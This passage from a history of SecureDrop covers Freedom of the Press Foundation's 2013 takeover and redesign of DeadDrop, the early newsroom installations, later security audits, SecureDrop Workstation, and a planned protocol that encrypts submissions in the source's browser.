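Freedom of the Press Foundation, then about a year old, asked Poulsen whether it could adopt the project. Its founders included Trevor Timm, a lawyer, and Micah Lee, a technologist, who both came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They had started the foundation largely to raise money for transparency journalism, especially WikiLeaks, after payment companies blocked donations to the site. Lee had also helped the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras learn to use encryption so they could talk to Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

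In OpenNews' *SecureDrop, the Open-Source Submission Platform for Journalists and Whistleblowers*, Timm wrote that the foundation took on DeadDrop because of the NSA scandal and the crackdown on whistleblowers. He wrote that it officially began managing the project in September and spent six weeks on upgrades before relaunching it. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) announced the takeover and the new name, SecureDrop, on October 15. This explains why the foundation's own posts give both September and October as the date of the takeover.

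Poulsen stayed on as an adviser. He said the goal had always been "to see it implemented in newsrooms far and wide." The foundation hired Dolan to maintain the code, install the system and teach journalists about security. Garrett Robinson, who had worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation and as a security engineer at Mozilla, became lead developer, so SecureDrop again had someone whose main job was to write the code.

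The foundation offered to install SecureDrop at news organizations, train their journalists and provide long-term technical support. Small organizations could also apply for help if they couldn't afford the equipment. But the foundation didn't run any drop boxes itself, as Schneier pointed out two days after the announcement. Each newsroom would still own its server, as Poulsen had wanted.

### The changes of late 2013

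The foundation based its changes on the August review. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) published a list of what it had and hadn't fixed by the relaunch, and promised to carry out "virtually all" of the review's recommendations. More changes followed in November, when programmers in at least sixteen cities joined a hackathon in Swartz's memory, many of them working on SecureDrop.

| Complaint in the review | Position by the end of 2013 |
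| --- | --- |
| Errors in the installation guide and scripts | Rewritten before the relaunch; installation simplified again in November |
| VPN could reveal where the servers were | Journalists' server moved to an onion service |
| Codenames hard to remember and type | More words, from a shorter list without accented letters |
| Codenames hashed too quickly | Slow hash function, bcrypt |
| No version numbers | Numbers from 0.1, shown on every page |
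| No way for journalists to delete submissions | File deletion and bulk downloads |
| Sources could connect without Tor | Warning page about Tor2web |
| No advice to sources on staying anonymous | Guides promised |
| Revealing metadata in documents | Warning to sources; no automatic removal |
| Server encrypted the documents | Unchanged |
| Junk submissions could swamp journalists | No full solution |

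The new codenames were much harder to guess. Their words came from Diceware, a list made for choosing passwords with dice. The standard list has 7,776 words. Security testers who tried the system that December received eight-word codenames, such as "baird wrath bohr vivid malady flam chris pogo." Eight words from the standard list give about 103 bits of entropy, compared with 68 for DeadDrop's four, which means 48 billion times as many possible codenames. The switch to bcrypt also made each guess slower. However, eight short words may not have been easier to remember than four strange ones.

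In November the developers combined the source and document servers into one, so newsrooms had one less machine to set up. An intruder who took over this machine would control both websites. But newsrooms probably gave up little security, because the two original servers had shared files and a break-in at the source server already exposed new documents as they arrived. The private key was still not kept on either server.

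The most serious unresolved complaint concerned metadata. SecureDrop included advice for sources to remove metadata from their files and a recommended program for doing so. The foundation wanted to build removal into the upload page but was wary of deleting metadata that journalists might need to check a document. It planned to let each news organization decide whether to turn on automatic removal, while the reviewers had wanted the source to choose.

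The foundation also considered letting sources encrypt documents with a browser extension, but wrote that this raised "many issues and open questions." It had no complete solution to floods of junk either, because a newsroom can't easily block a sender it can't identify. Timm counted 57 open tickets after the November hackathon and asked for volunteers.

### "No critical flaws"

When the foundation relaunched the software, it told newsrooms that the review had "found no critical flaws in the code of SecureDrop itself." Czeskis and colleagues had found no conventional vulnerabilities in the application, but the foundation's summary left out their conclusion that DeadDrop was not ready for ordinary users facing a state adversary.

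The foundation linked to the full review and admitted that DeadDrop had been "close to impossible" to install in its most secure form without its creators' help. It could fairly argue that since August it had dealt with three of the reviewers' five main reservations: the installation guide, the version numbers and the VPN. The metadata problem and the lack of advice to sources remained, and these could expose a source even if the code worked perfectly.

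The announcement therefore went too far by calling SecureDrop the strongest system "ever made available to media outlets" without mentioning the reviewers' verdict. The claim may have been true, since the competition was weak, but newsrooms also needed to know whether the system was strong enough.

### The first newsrooms

*Forbes* opened the first new installation on October 29, 2013, under the name SafeSource. BalkanLeaks, a Bulgarian site for leaked documents, followed the next day, and ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, followed on January 27, 2014.

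These dates agree with the Tow Center's history, which gives October for the first two and January for ProPublica. The Tow Center also writes that the foundation spent about ten months on the code before releasing a first working version, but that can't be right, because *Forbes* launched its installation less than two months after the foundation took over. The ten months may include work that continued into the summer of 2014. Schneier had expected the installations to begin in the first week of November, so *Forbes* was slightly ahead of schedule.

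More than a dozen installations were running by the summer of 2014. The Tow Center later counted about thirty, with over eighty organizations waiting for the foundation to help them install it. The foundation's small staff clearly could not keep up with demand. In December 2016 the Tor Project put the number of users at over three dozen. More recent figures are less exact, because one undated page from Freedom of the Press Foundation gives more than 60 media organizations and another, also undated, more than 70.

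*The New Yorker* kept its own system when the foundation took over. The Tor Project's 2016 list includes the magazine, and The Intercept (2017) still named it as a user that October. It is uncertain whether Strongbox is running today. If it is, it must have a new address, because Tor dropped support for its original 16-character type of .onion address in 2021.

A source can look up a news organization's .onion address in SecureDrop's official directory. Nieman Lab's guide to leaking repeats the directory's advice to compare that address with the one on the organization's own site, which makes it harder for an impostor to substitute a fake.

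### Later audits

Three testers from Cure53, a German security firm, spent five days examining SecureDrop in December 2013. They found about a dozen weaknesses, none of them critical, and called it a "very well-hardened application" (Heiderich, K. and Fäßler, 2013, *Pentest-Report SecureDrop 12.2013*). They excluded problems already reported in the August review, whether or not the foundation had fixed them, so their results don't confirm that the earlier repairs worked.

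Some of what they found could still have hurt a source. The cookie that kept a source logged in contained the codename in readable form. Unusual characters in a journalist's reply could crash the source's mailbox page and lock the source out. The page that warned about Tor2web linked to Tor2web's website, and anyone who clicked the link revealed to that site that they had come from SecureDrop.

Heiderich and colleagues also considered that a journalist bribed to expose a source could ask questions designed to reveal the source's identity, so they wanted SecureDrop to warn sources not to follow a journalist's instructions blindly. They thought the greatest challenge was now helping people with little technical skill use the technology without giving themselves away, rather than the technology itself.

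iSEC Partners, another security firm, carried out the next two audits. Leon (2015), in *iSEC reviews SecureDrop*, described the software as mature and well designed after the first of them. Salas and Leon (2015), in *Freedom of the Press SecureDrop Configuration Review & Application Penetration Test*, then reported ten issues, of which none was high in severity and one was medium. The servers downloaded operating-system updates over an unencrypted connection, so somebody watching could recognize a SecureDrop server from the packages it fetched, or block a security fix.

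By then the developers had added two-factor login for journalists, which requires a temporary code as well as a password. They had also changed the server to encrypt each upload with a temporary key, so that no readable copy reached the disk while the file was arriving.

Because the servers were now harder to attack, Salas and Leon thought an attacker might target the viewing station. It ran Tails, which lacked some of the servers' protections. If a journalist opened a malicious document, it could take over the station and then use a USB drive to carry data out. They judged this difficult but possible for a dedicated attacker.

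Freedom of the Press Foundation's documentation lists five audits of SecureDrop, the last by Leviathan Security in late 2018, but the list is out of date. According to the foundation's release notes, version 2.10.0, released in September 2024, fixed one medium-severity problem and several minor ones from an audit by 7ASecurity. The foundation has also announced a completed audit of its new program for journalists.

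### What remains of the 2013 design

SecureDrop still uses much of DeadDrop's design, including the onion service and the encryption on the server. Myers said in May 2025 that SecureDrop had used this design "more or less since 2013." The codename is now a seven-word passphrase with about 90 bits of entropy.

The current release of SecureDrop, 2.16.2, came out on October 29, 2026. A newsroom needs two servers, one to host the websites and one to monitor the first server, plus a firewall and equipment for the journalists. The foundation's recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. Setting up SecureDrop takes an administrator at least a day, and the foundation advises allowing a week for installation and testing. It also recommends assigning one to three journalists to check for submissions regularly.

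The biggest change is SecureDrop Workstation, which replaces the journalist's download computer and offline viewing station with one laptop. The laptop runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. One virtual machine can connect to the server while the journalist reads documents in another that has no internet connection.

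This removes much of the work that the 2013 reviewers expected would drive journalists away or tempt them to open files on their ordinary computers. But the separation now depends on software. A malicious document on the new laptop might reach the internet if it could break out of its virtual machine, whereas the old viewing station had no network connection. Since the old station protected only the journalists who used it, the change is probably worthwhile if it stops them from taking shortcuts.

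The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025). The foundation then announced the release of SecureDrop Inbox 1.0.0, a complete rewrite of the journalists' program, with full-text search and downloads that journalists can pause and resume. In the stable edition of the foundation's documentation, administrators still use the older arrangement, a separate computer with Tails, while in the development edition they use the Workstation.

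### Encrypting before the server

The foundation and researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, have designed a protocol that would encrypt messages and documents in the source's browser to keep readable documents off the server. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and formally analyzes its security.

The foundation couldn't simply use the encryption from Signal, the messaging app, because Signal keeps changing its keys during a conversation and has to store them between messages. To avoid leaving evidence on the source's computer, SecureDrop relies on Tor Browser to erase everything when the source closes it, so a returning source has only the passphrase.

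The server could store the keys in encrypted form, but Myers explained that a drop box may have only one or two users a day, so a new encrypted record would show that someone had probably just contacted the newsroom. Letting everyone download all the encrypted messages would avoid individual records but reveal how many messages there were.

Under the new protocol, a returning source would instead download a fixed number of encrypted clues (Myers used 500 as an example), and the source's browser would try to decrypt each one. One clue would open only if a reply was waiting, and it would give the browser the information it needed to fetch that message. Because the number of clues would stay the same and the server would make new ones for each request, an outsider who downloaded them every day couldn't tell whether the newsroom had received anything.

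Delivering the encryption program safely is still a problem. To solve it, the foundation is developing WEBCAT, a system for checking that a website's code is genuine. It has asked people to test an early version, WEBCAT Alpha.

The protocol could also let newsrooms keep the servers elsewhere, though Poulsen had wanted them in the newsroom. Berra and colleagues consider the need for physical servers a burden and designed the protocol so that a newsroom could rent space from a cloud provider. A court could still order the provider to hand over what it had, perhaps without the newsroom knowing, but the provider wouldn't have readable documents. In their tests, the protocol was fast enough to use in a browser. The foundation planned to begin integrating it into SecureDrop in 2026.
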